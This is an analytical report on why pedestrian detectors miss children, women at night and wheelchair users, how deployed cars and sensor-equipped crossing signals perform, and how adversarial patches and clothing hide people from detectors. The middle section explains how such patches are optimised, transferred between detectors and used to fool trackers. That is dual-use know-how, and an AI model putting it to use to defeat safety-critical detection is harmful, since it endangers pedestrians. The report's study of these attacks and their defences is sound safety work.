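Pedestrians who appear smaller in an image are shown in less detail. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have smaller bounding boxes, and they considered size the main reason detectors miss children more often than adults. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap would remain between a child and an adult of the same height in the image.

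A person's height in the image, in pixels, is

h = f × H / d

where H is the person's real height, d is the distance, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and a detector needs a figure 50 pixels tall. It can then detect an adult of 1.7 metres from 34 metres away, but a child of 1.2 metres only from 24 metres. With the braking assumptions used earlier, a car at 35 mph needs 25.3 metres to stop, so it could stop for the adult but not quite for the child.

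The study may also understate the gap at equal distances, because the children in the test were probably closer to the camera, on average, than the adults. With this camera, the 50-pixel minimum would exclude a child 30 metres away but include an adult standing beside her.

### Too few examples in training

A network usually learns to recognise common sights better than rare ones. If children are as rare in the training images as they were in the test images, the network can miss many of them without raising its average error much.

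Li and colleagues checked the effect of unbalanced data by keeping all the children in the test images and cutting the adults to 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of their original number. The age gap remained. But the networks had already been trained, so this check can't show whether training on more pictures of children would have helped. A better experiment would train the same network twice, once with few pictures of children and once with many, and compare the results.

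Wilson and colleagues came closer to this experiment for skin tone. Their training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, so they made errors on darker-skinned people count more in training. When they tripled the weight of those errors, the strict score for darker-skinned people rose from 53.5 to 58.3. The score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap narrowed only slightly.

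How common a pose is doesn't fully explain how often detectors miss people in that pose. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested eight detectors on almost 195,000 pedestrians in European cities. They missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, even though straight elbows were three times as common in the images. A bent elbow may produce a more distinctive outline.

### Low contrast and darkness

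Detectors may miss women more often than men in the dark. In the first version of their study, Li and colleagues reported miss rates of about 20 percent for both women and men by day, but 40.1 percent for women and 36.6 percent for men at night. The latest version still reports a significant gap at night. Women's smaller average height is unlikely to explain the gap, because there was no such gap by day. Differences in clothing might explain it, but the researchers did not label clothes.

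For age, the first version reported that the gap grew from 22 points by day to 27 at night. This is weak evidence because the night-time European set contained only 68 children, so a few more or fewer misses would noticeably change the result.

In the latest version, the age gap stayed between 18 and 21 points at all three levels of contrast, so low contrast does not seem to be its main cause. But the researchers measured contrast across the whole image, so a street with bright signs and deep shadows counts as high-contrast even if a child in a dark coat is standing against a dark wall. To isolate the effect of contrast, they would have had to compare each person's brightness with that of the background immediately around them.

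### Posture and mobility aids

Detection also depends on whether someone is standing or walking and which way they face. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs straight and close together than for people with bent knees or open legs. For people seen from the side, it was 3 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. People waiting at the kerb often stand with their legs together, and people crossing the road are usually side-on to approaching cars.

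These differences were almost the same among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size does not explain them. A similar check for age would show how much of the gap between children and adults comes from size.

At a threshold of 0.75, training a small version of the general detector YOLOv12 on pedestrian images cut the gap between the two leg positions from 12.6 to 6.8 points but widened the gap between side and front views from 4.7 to 7.2 points. Carmakers therefore can't assume that training on more pedestrian images will improve detection equally for all pedestrians.

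Wheelchair users present several of these difficulties at once. A seated adult is about as tall as a child, and the wheels and frame change the outline of the lower body. If someone is pushing the wheelchair, non-maximum suppression may delete one of the two people's boxes. A car that detects both people may still predict their path badly if it treats the wheelchair as a separate object.

For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers and sorted them into nine categories. The labels distinguish an occupied wheelchair from an empty one that someone is pushing, and mark the pusher and the seated person separately. Of the seven detectors tested, YOLOX, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN did best, and the choice among three tracking methods made little difference. This ranking helps engineers choose a detector, but it doesn't show whether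 a car on sale today misses wheelchair users more often than people on foot.

### Do cars on the road have the same gaps?

The main objection to this research is that it didn't test the detectors used in cars. Wilson and colleagues called theirs "research-grade". Jie Zhang of King's College London, who worked on the 2023 study, replied that carmakers don't disclose their software but usually build it on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that it has the same problems. Li and colleagues give this some support by noting that Apollo, a Chinese driving platform, uses YOLOX.

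Zhang is too confident in this conclusion, though. Two companies can use the same network design but train it on very different images, and a car also tracks people across frames instead of judging single photographs. PRNet missed 44 percent of clearly visible adults, which makes it a poor guide to how a modern robotaxi performs. The study gives carmakers good reason to check their own systems for an age gap, but they can't use it to estimate how large that gap is.

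Another reply is that lidar and radar do not depend on skin colour. For skin tone this is a strong argument, because radar doesn't record colour and most lidars use near-infrared light, which the pigment in skin absorbs much less than visible light. Clothes also cover most of the body. But the argument doesn't apply to Tesla's camera-only cars, and it applies only weakly to cars that brake only when the camera recognises a person. Two of the three cars in the IIHS clothing study seemed to work this way.

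The argument is even weaker for children, because they are also smaller targets for lidar. A 1.2-metre child with the same proportions as a 1.7-metre adult has about half the area facing the car, so she reflects about half as many laser pulses at the same distance. A wheelchair's metal frame may return a strong radar echo, but the echo would not show that a person is sitting in it.

There is little public evidence on which pedestrians deployed systems miss more often. The Waymo car in Santa Monica apparently detected a nine-year-old girl as soon as she came into view, but that is one child in daylight. Waymo's seven pedestrian-injury crashes are too few to compare by age, skin tone or disability. The IIHS and AAA night tests used adult dummies. The new federal braking standard includes a child dummy, which should reveal gross failures, but a car that passes may still detect children less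 reliably than adults.

The most direct evidence about children comes from Cruise, whose robotaxis carried lidar, radar and cameras. In late 2023, The Intercept, a news site, obtained internal documents showing that the company knew its cars had trouble detecting children. According to one document quoted in InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*, the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". After running simulations, Cruise could not rule out that a fully autonomous car might have struck a child. Futurism reports that the cars became worse at identifying children while the company tried to fix the problem, though no child is known to have been hit.

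These documents show that having several kinds of sensor does not guarantee good detection of children, but they don't give a miss rate to compare with the one for adults. Detection was also not the only problem, since the software recognised a child-sized dummy in one test drive and the car still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*.

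## Printed patterns that hide people from detectors

Detectors usually miss people by accident, because of poor light, unusual clothing or gaps in the detectors' training. Researchers can also cause misses deliberately with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a detector miss or mislabel whatever carries it. The detector may give a person wearing the patch a score too low to report, even though another human would still see a person with a garish picture on their chest.

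In photographs, the best patches hide people from many common detectors. The evidence that they could make a car hit someone is much weaker, because it comes mostly from simulators and from tests at walking pace or a metre from the camera.

### How the pattern works

A neural network computes its confidence score from the pixels through a long series of simple steps, so a computer can calculate how a slight change to any pixel would raise or lower the score. To make a patch, researchers leave the network unchanged and make many small adjustments to the pattern, each chosen to lower the score for "person".

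Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give the problem in a general form. With a term for printing added, it is

choose p to minimise E[S(x, t, p)] + a·R(p) + b·C(p)

Here p is the pattern, x is a photograph of a person, and t is a simulated viewing condition, such as a distance or an angle. S is the detector's score for "person" after the computer pastes the pattern into the photograph, and E is the average over all photographs and conditions. R measures how rough the pattern is, C measures how badly its colours would print, and a and b are the weights on these two terms.

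S must account for every box around the person. The woman in the dark coat had three boxes above the threshold, so if a pattern lowered only the highest score, the software would still detect her from the other two. Many methods therefore minimise the highest score among all the boxes, whichever box has it at the time.

The average E makes the pattern work in more than one picture, a method researchers call expectation over transformations. At each step the computer randomly shrinks, rotates, darkens or bends the pattern before pasting it into a picture, so a pattern that works only from one angle barely lowers the average. But a low average doesn't guarantee that a person stays hidden. If the score is 0.1 at 3 metres and 0.6 at 8 metres, the average is 0.35, below the threshold, yet the detector still finds the person at 8 metres.

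R is usually the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Two neighbours with brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.8 add 0.6 to it. This term penalises fine detail, which is useless on the road because a distant camera blurs it. With the camera from the earlier example (a focal length of 1,000 pixels), a sheet of A4 paper is 52 pixels wide at 4 metres but about 10 at 20 metres. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, also trained their patch, AdvAD, without this term. The average precision of one detector under attack rose from 29 to 38 percent, which means the patch was weaker.

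A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and a camera then changes the printed colours again. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) account for this by keeping the average brightness of their patch, TriPatch, near the middle of the range and requiring some variation around it.

Making a patch look natural usually makes it less effective. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, an early patch that didn't have to look natural reduced the YOLOv3 detector's average precision to 14 percent, while one designed to look like an ordinary picture reduced it only to 35 percent.

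### From a cardboard square to whole garments

In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé introduced the best-known early patch, a cardboard square that a person held in front of their body to defeat surveillance cameras. It had to stay flat and face the camera.

In 2020, Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern on a T-shirt. Because cloth wrinkles as its wearer moves, they added simulated folds to the transformations, using a method that bends an image smoothly between fixed points. In 2022, Hu, Huang and colleagues extended the idea to a texture that covers a whole garment, so that part of the pattern is visible from any side.

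Whole garments have improved since then. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 90 percent at most angles around the wearer. An earlier adversarial camouflage worked only from some angles. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, which suggests that a busy pattern alone doesn't hide anyone.

### Patches for traffic

Researchers computed most of these patches on photographs about 600 pixels wide, in which people fill much of the frame. Images from car cameras are 1,200 to 1,900 pixels wide, and most pedestrians in them are small. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents P³A, a patch designed for such images. The table compares P³A with TriPatch and AdvAD.

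| Patch | Detectors tested | Result on existing images | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P³A | 11 | Completely hid at least one person in 45 to 66% of driving images, depending on the detector used to compute it | A car approached a standing person at about 7 km/h |
| TriPatch | 8 | Cut average precision for people to between 1 and 28% on the detector used to compute it | People wore it 0.5 to 1.5 m from a camera |
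| AdvAD | 3 | Cut average precision for all kinds of object to 28%, compared with 50% for a plain white patch | Photographs only, with people shown indoors |

These percentages measure different things. Cao and colleagues argue that average precision exaggerates the danger. If a patch splits one good box into two poor ones, one around the head and one around the legs, average precision falls sharply, but a car would still brake for either box. They therefore count a person as hidden only if no box overlaps that person at all.

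Their own data support the argument. T-SEA, an earlier patch with a carefully computed pattern, reduced the average precision of the detector Faster R-CNN to 53 percent, compared with 83 percent for a patch of random noise. But T-SEA was hardly better than noise by the stricter measure of how often a patch completely hid someone, which it did in 26 percent of images, compared with 23 percent for the noise.

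The noise result also shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the body. In driving images with several small pedestrians, a square on each chest, whatever its pattern, will sometimes make a detector miss someone. Many of the misses in the P³A figures would therefore have happened with a plain square too.

For the physical test, Cao and colleagues fixed an A4 print to the chest of a person who stood still and faced the car. A phone inside the car filmed the approach from 20 metres, and they ran the detector YOLOv4-tiny on the video. With blank paper on the chest, it found the person reliably. With P³A, it missed the person for up to 69 frames in a row, or 2.30 seconds. At 7 km/h, or 1.94 metres per second, the car covered

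1.94 × 2.30 ≈ 4.5 metres

in that time. Three earlier patches hid the person for only 0.17 to 0.40 seconds, or 0.3 to 0.8 metres. This is a large improvement, although it comes from a single detector and apparently one recording per patch.

Besides lowering the confidence score, TriPatch is designed to push the detector's boxes away from the person and make them overlap, so that non-maximum suppression deletes more of them. Yan and colleagues tested a print 24 centimetres square at three distances, up to 1.5 metres, and three angles, 20 times each. They report high success rates, especially from straight ahead. A car that has to stop within 1.5 metres can't be going faster than about 5 mph, so the test is relevant to an indoor security camera but has almost no bearing on traffic.

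Zhu and colleagues tested AdvAD in a driving simulator too, but placed the patch on trucks. They describe its success in the physical world as consistently high but give no rate.

### From one detector to another

An attacker rarely knows which detector a car uses, so a patch has to work on detectors other than the one used to compute it. Cao and colleagues computed P³A against YOLOv2, and the table shows how well it worked on others, measured by the share of images in which at least one person disappeared completely.

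| Detector under attack | P³A | Random noise | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used to compute the patch) | 71% | 16% | 55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47% | 23% | 24 |
| YOLOv5 | 36% | 22% | 14 |
| YOLOv4 | 31% | 18% | 13 |

The patch lost more than half of its advantage over noise when used against detectors it was not computed for. It also hid someone from newer detectors, in 38 percent of images with YOLOv8 and 45 percent with YOLO11, which dates from 2024. Cao and colleagues give no noise figures for these two, so the patch's advantage over noise is unclear there.

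AdvAD computed one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together to improve transfer to other detectors. Of the three detectors tested, only SSD was not used to compute the patch. Its average precision fell to 32 percent with the patch, compared with 52 percent with a white patch. This is good transfer, but SSD is an older detector, from 2016.

A carmaker's detector may differ from all of these because the company trains it on its own images. Keeping the detector secret protects it only partly, though. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* that an attacker could buy or rent the same model of car and study its software.

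### From the laboratory to the road

Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they thought hiding a person further away was unlikely to cause serious danger. They are right at walking pace, but at normal speeds it is likely to. With the braking assumptions used earlier, a car can stop within 4.5 metres only if it is travelling below about 12 mph. A faster car would have to start braking before reaching the stretch where P³A hid the person continuously. The detector must have found the person at least occasionally before that stretch, since no gap in detection lasted longer than 2.3 seconds and the whole approach took about ten.

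Patches tend to work less well at a distance. When Zheng and colleagues filmed 30 printed patches, the detector's average precision rose from about 60 percent at close range to 85 percent at 9 metres, the farthest distance tested. Brighter light also made the patches less effective. A pattern on the chest is barely in view when its wearer crosses the road. Covering a whole garment with the pattern keeps it in view, but the wearer then needs an entire outfit.

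#### Tracking over time

A car that has already detected a pedestrian can keep tracking them through a few missed frames. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, examined a common setting in which the tracker drops an object only after two seconds without a detection, or 60 frames at 30 frames a second. They concluded that an attack would need a success rate of at least 98 percent per frame. Even that is barely enough if misses are independent, since the chance of 60 in a row is

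0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30%

At a success rate of 90 percent, it is only 0.2 percent.

This protection can fail because a patch stays on the person for the whole approach and tends to cause long runs of misses. The 69-frame run that P³A achieved would have exceeded the limit. Some trackers also have much lower limits; the settings that later researchers took from the Apollo platform drop an object after six missed frames.

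Jia and colleagues also devised an attack that misleads the car's tracker by deleting an object's box and creating another slightly to one side. The tracker accepts the false box, computes a false sideways speed and predicts that the object is moving out of the way. In 20 recorded clips, attacking three frames worked nearly every time, whereas only deleting the box for three frames worked in at most 25 percent of cases. However, the researchers altered the video digitally, and their examples were mostly vehicles. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) describes an attack on trackers that follow pedestrians.

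#### Complete driving systems

The most informative study is by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They measured how often attacks fooled a detector at each distance, then removed detections at the same rates in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. They first tested published attacks on stop signs, which fooled the detectors in about 45 percent of frames on average. The car still stopped every time because it was already tracking the sign before it needed to brake.

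The adversarial T-shirt caused many more collisions, with the simulated car hitting the pedestrian in 47 percent of runs. Wang and colleagues then recomputed the pattern, giving more weight to the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake, and the collision rate rose to 82 percent. The table averages their results for three detectors, and each figure is based on 30 runs.

| Speed | Collisions, original pattern | Collisions, recomputed pattern |
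|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |

Longer stopping distances would explain the rise with speed, but old detectors may also be a large part of the cause. In the same study, YOLOv2 detected no ordinary stop signs beyond 20 metres, so it may also miss distant people whatever they wear. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so we can't tell how many of the collisions the pattern caused. The simulated car also relied on its camera alone.

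*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested a different goal in simulation, making a car stop for a stop sign that doesn't exist. Pedestrians wore shirts printed with a pattern disguised as a red flower. A single pedestrian wearing the pattern never stopped the car in ten runs, even though the driving software reported more stop signs than usual. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern and walked along with the car stopped it in five runs out of ten, but a plain picture of the flower stopped it in three and ordinary shirts in one. With ten runs each, these differences could be due to chance.

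All the collisions counted in these studies happened in simulators. Attacking a pedestrian this way would also be awkward, since the attacker would have to get the victim to wear the pattern. People who want to avoid detection by roadside surveillance cameras have a much more obvious motive to wear the pattern themselves.

Patches are still useful to carmakers as a severe test. In a review of test methods, industry engineers rated the T-shirt attack as highly relevant because ordinary clothes already cause similar failures (*From Research to Practice*, 2026). Some colours blend into the background, and the software then misses part or all of the pedestrian.

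### Other sensors

A pattern printed on a shirt doesn't change a radar echo, and it has little effect on the distances that lidar measures. A car with either sensor should still detect that something is in the road. Whether it brakes depends on how it combines the sensors' data.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving systems, distinguishes two kinds of sensor fusion. Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data before detection. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software pairs a lidar box with a camera box if they overlap enough. If the software ignores unpaired boxes, a pattern that hides a person from the camera's detector also makes the software ignore the lidar's box. Two of the three cars in the IIHS clothing tests seemed to have a similar weakness.

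Attackers can also target several sensors at once. Khan and colleagues cite work on specially shaped objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar together. They also simulated an attack that combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals to make a car detect an obstacle that isn't there. Such attacks show that adding sensors doesn't make a car immune, but they require a manufactured object or a laser aimed at the car, which is much harder to arrange than a printed shirt. Few of the 48 studies attacked sensor fusion, and the reviewers found little testing in real traffic.

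Clothing may also defeat some detectors that use an extra camera. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes garments designed to evade detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, which might otherwise be a good backup for driving at night. The clothing has to change the wearer's heat image as well as the visible one.

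Another possible defence is three-dimensional detection, in which software uses several cameras to locate each object in the space around the car. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) fooled six versions of such software with posters that resembled the road surface. When they inserted a 2-by-4-metre poster into driving images, the software reported a vehicle within 2 metres of it in 37 to 63 percent of attempts, compared with at most 8 percent for random posters.

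This is a false alarm, the opposite of a missed pedestrian. It shows that three-dimensional detection from cameras is vulnerable, but not how easily a pattern could hide a pedestrian from it. On one version, a photograph of a real car worked almost as well as the computed poster, creating a false vehicle in 45 percent of attempts, compared with 49 percent for the poster.

### Defences and their costs

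The simplest defence is to train the detector on images that contain adversarial patterns. This works best against patterns that the engineers already have. Attackers can respond by computing a new one, which is why the designers of the road posters built a program that produces many different posters. Varied training data helps against new patterns. Zheng and colleagues assembled 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch, and training existing defences on them improved average precision by about 15 percent.

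Other defences look for the patch and cover it or paint over it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on photographs of people. Without a defence, patches reduced average precision for people to 31 percent, averaged over 11 detectors. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised it to about 76 percent. Against the patch each handled worst, NutNet reached 56 percent and PAD 41 percent.

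PAD took about 30 seconds to process each image, during which a car at 25 mph travels more than 300 metres. NutNet took 71 milliseconds, during which the same car travels about 0.8 metres. That delay might be acceptable, but at ten frames a second it would use up most of the time between frames before the detector started.

Results on photographs of people also don't carry over well to driving. Cao and colleagues found that NAPGuard located patches with an average precision of 99 percent on the kind of images it had trained on, but only 43 to 58 percent on four sets of driving images. On two of the four sets, PAD's attempts to remove the patches increased the share of images with a hidden person, in one case from 38 to 51 percent. PAD often missed the small patches, and it blacked out harmless parts of the scene, such as buildings behind the pedestrians.

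An attacker who knows about a defence can search for a pattern that defeats both the detector and the defence. Zheng and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks got past many existing defences. Defences that use some randomness, or that rely on properties common to all patches, were harder to defeat.

Certified methods aim to avoid this race with a mathematical guarantee. A typical one runs the detector on many copies of an image, each with a different part masked. If the patch is small enough to fit under one mask, at least one copy is free of it, so no pattern on the patch can change the result for that copy. The guarantee holds only for patches up to a size and number that the engineers fix in advance, and the extra runs take time. The method also gives little protection against a patterned outfit, because a mask large enough to cover the pattern would cover the person too.

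Cars could also compare readings from their different sensors. If lidar measures an upright object the size of a person where the camera detects nobody, the car can slow down without knowing what the object is. Khan and colleagues found a lack of defences that make this comparison. Such defences would cause more false alarms.

Chen and colleagues simulated a related safeguard with openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to more than 300 models of car. They imitated the effect of patches placed on the car ahead and on the road surface. Emergency braking helped much more when it had its own sensor than when it relied on the camera that the patches fooled. The braking also has to be switched on, and the researchers note that some cars disable it while driver assistance is active, as Uber did with the Volvo in Tempe.

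A similar check is consistency over time. A pedestrian who was 15 metres ahead a moment ago can't vanish, so a car could brake when one suddenly disappears from its detections, instead of treating the road as clear. Cruise's robotaxi already had part of this defence, because it braked for occupied space that it could not identify, and a person whose printed pattern removes the label "person" still occupies space.

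## Crossing signals that sense pedestrians

A roadside detector can protect people by controlling the traffic lights at a crossing. Britain's puffin crossing (short for "pedestrian user-friendly intelligent") does this with two kinds of sensor mounted on top of the signals. After a pedestrian presses the button to cross, one sensor monitors the kerb. If it no longer detects anyone there, the controller can cancel the request so that traffic doesn't stop for someone who has walked away or already crossed. The other sensor monitors the road and keeps traffic at red while a slow walker finishes crossing, up to a maximum time.

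The pedestrian's green signal starts only if someone has pressed the button since the last pedestrian green, traffic has had its maximum green time, and the kerb sensor still detects a person waiting. If the person leaves first, the system cancels the request. Transport for London was developing the same function in 2014 under the name "call cancel", according to its *TfL to launch world-leading trials of intelligent pedestrian technology* (2014).

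### When a sensor misses someone

If a person stands outside the kerb sensor's detection area, the sensor gives the same reading as it does for an empty pavement. The controller may then cancel their request to cross, and they wait for a green signal that won't come. They can press the button again if they realise what has happened, though this is harder for a blind person. They may also lose patience and cross on red.

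Some sensors also stop detecting people who stand still, as people at a kerb usually do. Researchers in Florida compared two microwave radar systems with a thermal camera, which forms an image from heat. Only the thermal system kept detecting people who hardly moved, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automatic Pedestrian Detection Technology Can Successfully Detect Pedestrians* (2021). When the researchers connected it to a real signal, it requested a green for 90 percent of waiting pedestrians. If people left early, it withheld or withdrew the request 97 percent of the time, which spared drivers a needless stop. The 97 percent figure does not measure how often someone who is still waiting loses the green.

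If the sensor misses a slow walker on the road, the signal can change before they finish crossing. Suppose a crossing is 12 metres wide and its minimum time is 10 seconds, enough for someone walking at 1.2 metres per second. A man with a walking frame who manages 0.8 metres per second needs 15 seconds, so after 10 he still has 4 metres to go. If the sensor detects him, the traffic light stays red for another 5 seconds. If it misses him, drivers get a green light while he is in front of them. Drivers waiting at the stop line will probably see him and wait, but a driver who approaches a green light at speed may not expect him.

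A controller can ignore brief misses at the kerb, much as a car's tracker does, by cancelling a request only after several seconds without a detection. Brief misses are harder to ignore once a pedestrian is on the road, because a miss just as the minimum time runs out can let traffic go while they are still crossing.

### False alarms and failed sensors

A false alarm at the kerb keeps a crossing request active after the person has left, and one on the road holds traffic at red in front of an empty crossing. Both mostly just delay drivers. A needless red light is much less dangerous than needless hard braking, because drivers get the usual amber warning. Engineers can therefore set a lower detection threshold for a crossing than for a car. But drivers who keep stopping at empty crossings may start to ignore the signal.

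A dead sensor and an empty road can both produce no output. In a fail-safe design, the sensor sends a continuous signal while its area is empty, and the controller treats any loss of that signal as a person present. If the kerb sensor fails, the crossing works like an ordinary push-button crossing. If the road sensor fails, everyone gets the maximum crossing time. Traffic waits longer than necessary, but pedestrians are no worse off.

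This fallback doesn't help if a sensor has a dirty lens or points the wrong way and keeps reporting an empty road. Tesla's degradation detection has the same problem with glare. At a crossing, button presses at least provide a check on the sensor. If people press the button fifty times in a day and the kerb sensor detects nobody, the sensor is almost certainly faulty.

### Adding time and taking it away

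In 2023 and 2024, the City of Bellevue in Washington State tested a system that could only add crossing time. Pedestrians at American junctions usually cross while the traffic beside them has a green light. If two lidars detected someone still in the crosswalk when that light was about to turn yellow, the controller kept it green for up to 5 more seconds, which held the traffic waiting to drive over the crosswalk at red.

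City staff compared the system's detections with video. In July 2023, while the system was only recording what it would have done, it missed 4 of 292 people, or 1.4 percent. In January 2024, when it was controlling the signal, it missed 13 of 184, or 7 percent. Many of the people it missed were at the edge of the crosswalk or had a scooter or pushchair. The true rates may be higher, because staff checked only daytime hours and did not count people who walked well outside the crosswalk.

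Even at 7 percent, these misses left nobody worse off than before, because everyone still got the normal crossing time. If a kerb sensor that can cancel requests missed people at the same rate, some of those people would lose a green signal that an ordinary button would have given them. This is the main reason to prefer a system that only adds time.

However, the advantage depends on the minimum crossing time. If engineers cut it from 15 seconds to 10 because they expect the sensor to extend it for anyone who needs longer, the man with the walking frame will be worse off than with no sensor if it misses him. Bellevue instead lengthened its fixed crossing times in October 2023. About a third of detected crossings would have triggered an extension before the change, but only a tenth did afterward, apparently because the longer fixed times gave more pedestrians enough time to cross.

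The extensions had little clear effect on traffic. The average signal cycle grew from 134 to 137 seconds in December and did not change in January. Congestion was worse in the January week with extensions, but more cars also used the junction that week.

London has tried a different default at 18 crossings, where pedestrians have a green signal until a sensor detects an approaching vehicle. If the sensor misses a vehicle, the driver waits at a red light and the pedestrians keep their green. Transport for London's *New TfL data shows success of innovative ‘pedestrian priority’ traffic signals* (2022) reports an extra 56 minutes of green a day for pedestrians at the average site and a 13 percent rise in their compliance with the signals. The largest delay was 9 seconds for buses and 11 seconds for other traffic. This default suits places with many pedestrians and gaps in the traffic, but would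 change little on a road with constant traffic.

### Signals with trained detectors

Simple sensors detect only that something is in a zone. Newer systems use trained detectors, like those in cars, to identify and count people and sometimes to predict whether they want to cross.

One reason to use signals that sense pedestrians is that many people don't press the button. In a Minnesota study, only 55 to 82 percent of people who intended to cross pressed it, depending on the junction. A detector works best as an addition to the button. If 70 percent of people press it and a camera detects 90 percent of the rest, 97 percent get a green signal.

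Vienna has converted about 30 of its roughly 200 push-button signals to use cameras, according to Infostart's *Ha erre jár, jól figyeljen, már AI jelzőlámpák irányítják a forgalmat* (2026). The cameras cover about 30 square metres around each crossing, and software from Graz University of Technology requests a green for anyone who seems to want to cross. Slovenske novice's *Ta evropska prestolnica uvaja pametne semaforje* adds that the system can lengthen the green when it recognises a wheelchair, pram or walking aid. If the software fails to recognise a wheelchair, its user gets only the ordinary time.

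In Cambridge, software from the company VivaCity has used camera detections to control signals. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local digital programme, says the sensors' classification accuracy is 97 percent and that Transport for London validated this figure. But classification accuracy measures how often the software correctly labels what it has detected, not how many people it missed. VivaCity's chief executive says these cameras detect pedestrians better than older methods do.

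American cities are also expanding their use of these systems. Blu Radio's *Semáforos tendrán inteligencia artificial para combatir los trancones y prevenir accidentes* reports that Nashville is adding lidar signals that give people more time to cross and can stop cars from turning right on red while someone is crossing. In August 2026, Las Vegas switched on cameras at 16 junctions that light up people as they cross. Jalopnik's *New AI That Detects Body Language And Eye Contact* objects that lighting can't stop a drunk or distracted driver. That is true, but it may help sober, attentive drivers at night, when most pedestrian deaths happen.

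Vendors' own figures can be almost useless for judging safety. In Peachtree Corners, Georgia, the company ConnVas reported three false alarms over 72 hours and more than 220 pedestrian crossings, according to ITS International. False alarms don't include pedestrians the system failed to detect, so a system could match that result and still miss many people.

### What independent tests found

Independent test results vary widely. Minnesota's transport department tested five commercial systems between 2021 and 2023, and its *Passive Pedestrian Detection Analysis* (2024) reports accuracies between 23 and 83 percent. Vendor updates then improved some systems and made others worse, and none met the department's pass mark.

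The most detailed comparison comes from a closed test site in Virginia. The Federal Highway Administration's *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Detection and Volumetric Data* (2025) describes two rounds of tests there with thermal cameras and one with lidar. The table shows the share of people each sensor counted.

| Who crossed | Thermal, first round | Thermal, second round | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
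| One adult | 87% | 84% | 100% |
| Child dummy | 99% | 88% | 0% |
| Wheelchair user | 97% | 91% | 66% |
| Three adults close together | 47% | 38% | 33% |
| All except groups, by day | 94% | 84% | 53% |
| All except groups, at night | Over 99% | 90% | 53% |

The day and night rows include cyclists and scooter riders. Thermal cameras did better at night, probably because a warm body stands out more against a cool road. The child dummy result may overstate how well they detect children, though, because the researchers warmed the dummy with heating pads at about 60°C, far hotter than a child's skin.

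The lidar never detected the child dummy in 64 crossings. The Federal Highway Administration's *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Detection and Volumetric Data Quality With Lidar Sensors* suggests that the dummy's path may not have suited the sensor's position and calls for another test. Position may also explain the results for wheelchair users. The lidar detected those moving at 2 mph, slow enough to need extra crossing time, in all 16 crossings away from the junction but in none of 16 at the junction, where the crossing began almost directly beneath the sensor.

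The low figures for groups matter less for signals than for counting people, because a signal has to detect only one person in a group to hold traffic. But some sets of eight group crossings produced fewer than eight detections, which means the lidar missed everyone in at least 6 of the 64 crossings. The manufacturers have since replaced both kinds of sensor with newer models, which may do better.

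None of these tests took place in bad weather. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of Dynamic Passive Pedestrian Detection* describes a field study in Oregon that included some. Thermal sensors worked better in low light and bad weather than in clear sunshine, and were more accurate overall than an optical camera. A detection counted as valid only if it started within a second and lasted until the person left the zone. This is a sensible standard for signals, because a sensor that loses someone halfway across is of little use for extending the green.

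Crowds also seem to make detection harder on real streets. In *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3*, Talas, Ozbay and colleagues (2021) checked New York's thermal cameras against 20 hours of video. At a busy Brooklyn junction, the cameras detected 91 percent of pedestrians at night but only 68 percent in the evening peak, when about 500 people an hour were crossing. At a quiet site in Queens, the rate fell to 57 percent in the morning, but only about 14 people an hour were crossing then, so chance could explain much of that result.

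### Conflicts and injuries

There is much less evidence on whether sensors prevent injuries. A 2005 study for the UK Department for Transport found fewer pedestrian accidents at puffin crossings than at the older pelican crossings, which have no sensors. But puffins also put the pedestrian signal on the near side of the road, which lets people watch the traffic while they wait, so the sensors may not account for the whole difference.

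An older before-and-after study tested microwave or infrared sensors added to push-button signals in Los Angeles, Phoenix and Rochester, New York. The Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluation of Automated Pedestrian Detection at Signalized Intersections* reports significantly fewer conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians, and fewer people starting to cross against the signal. The buttons still worked, so the sensors could only add requests to cross.

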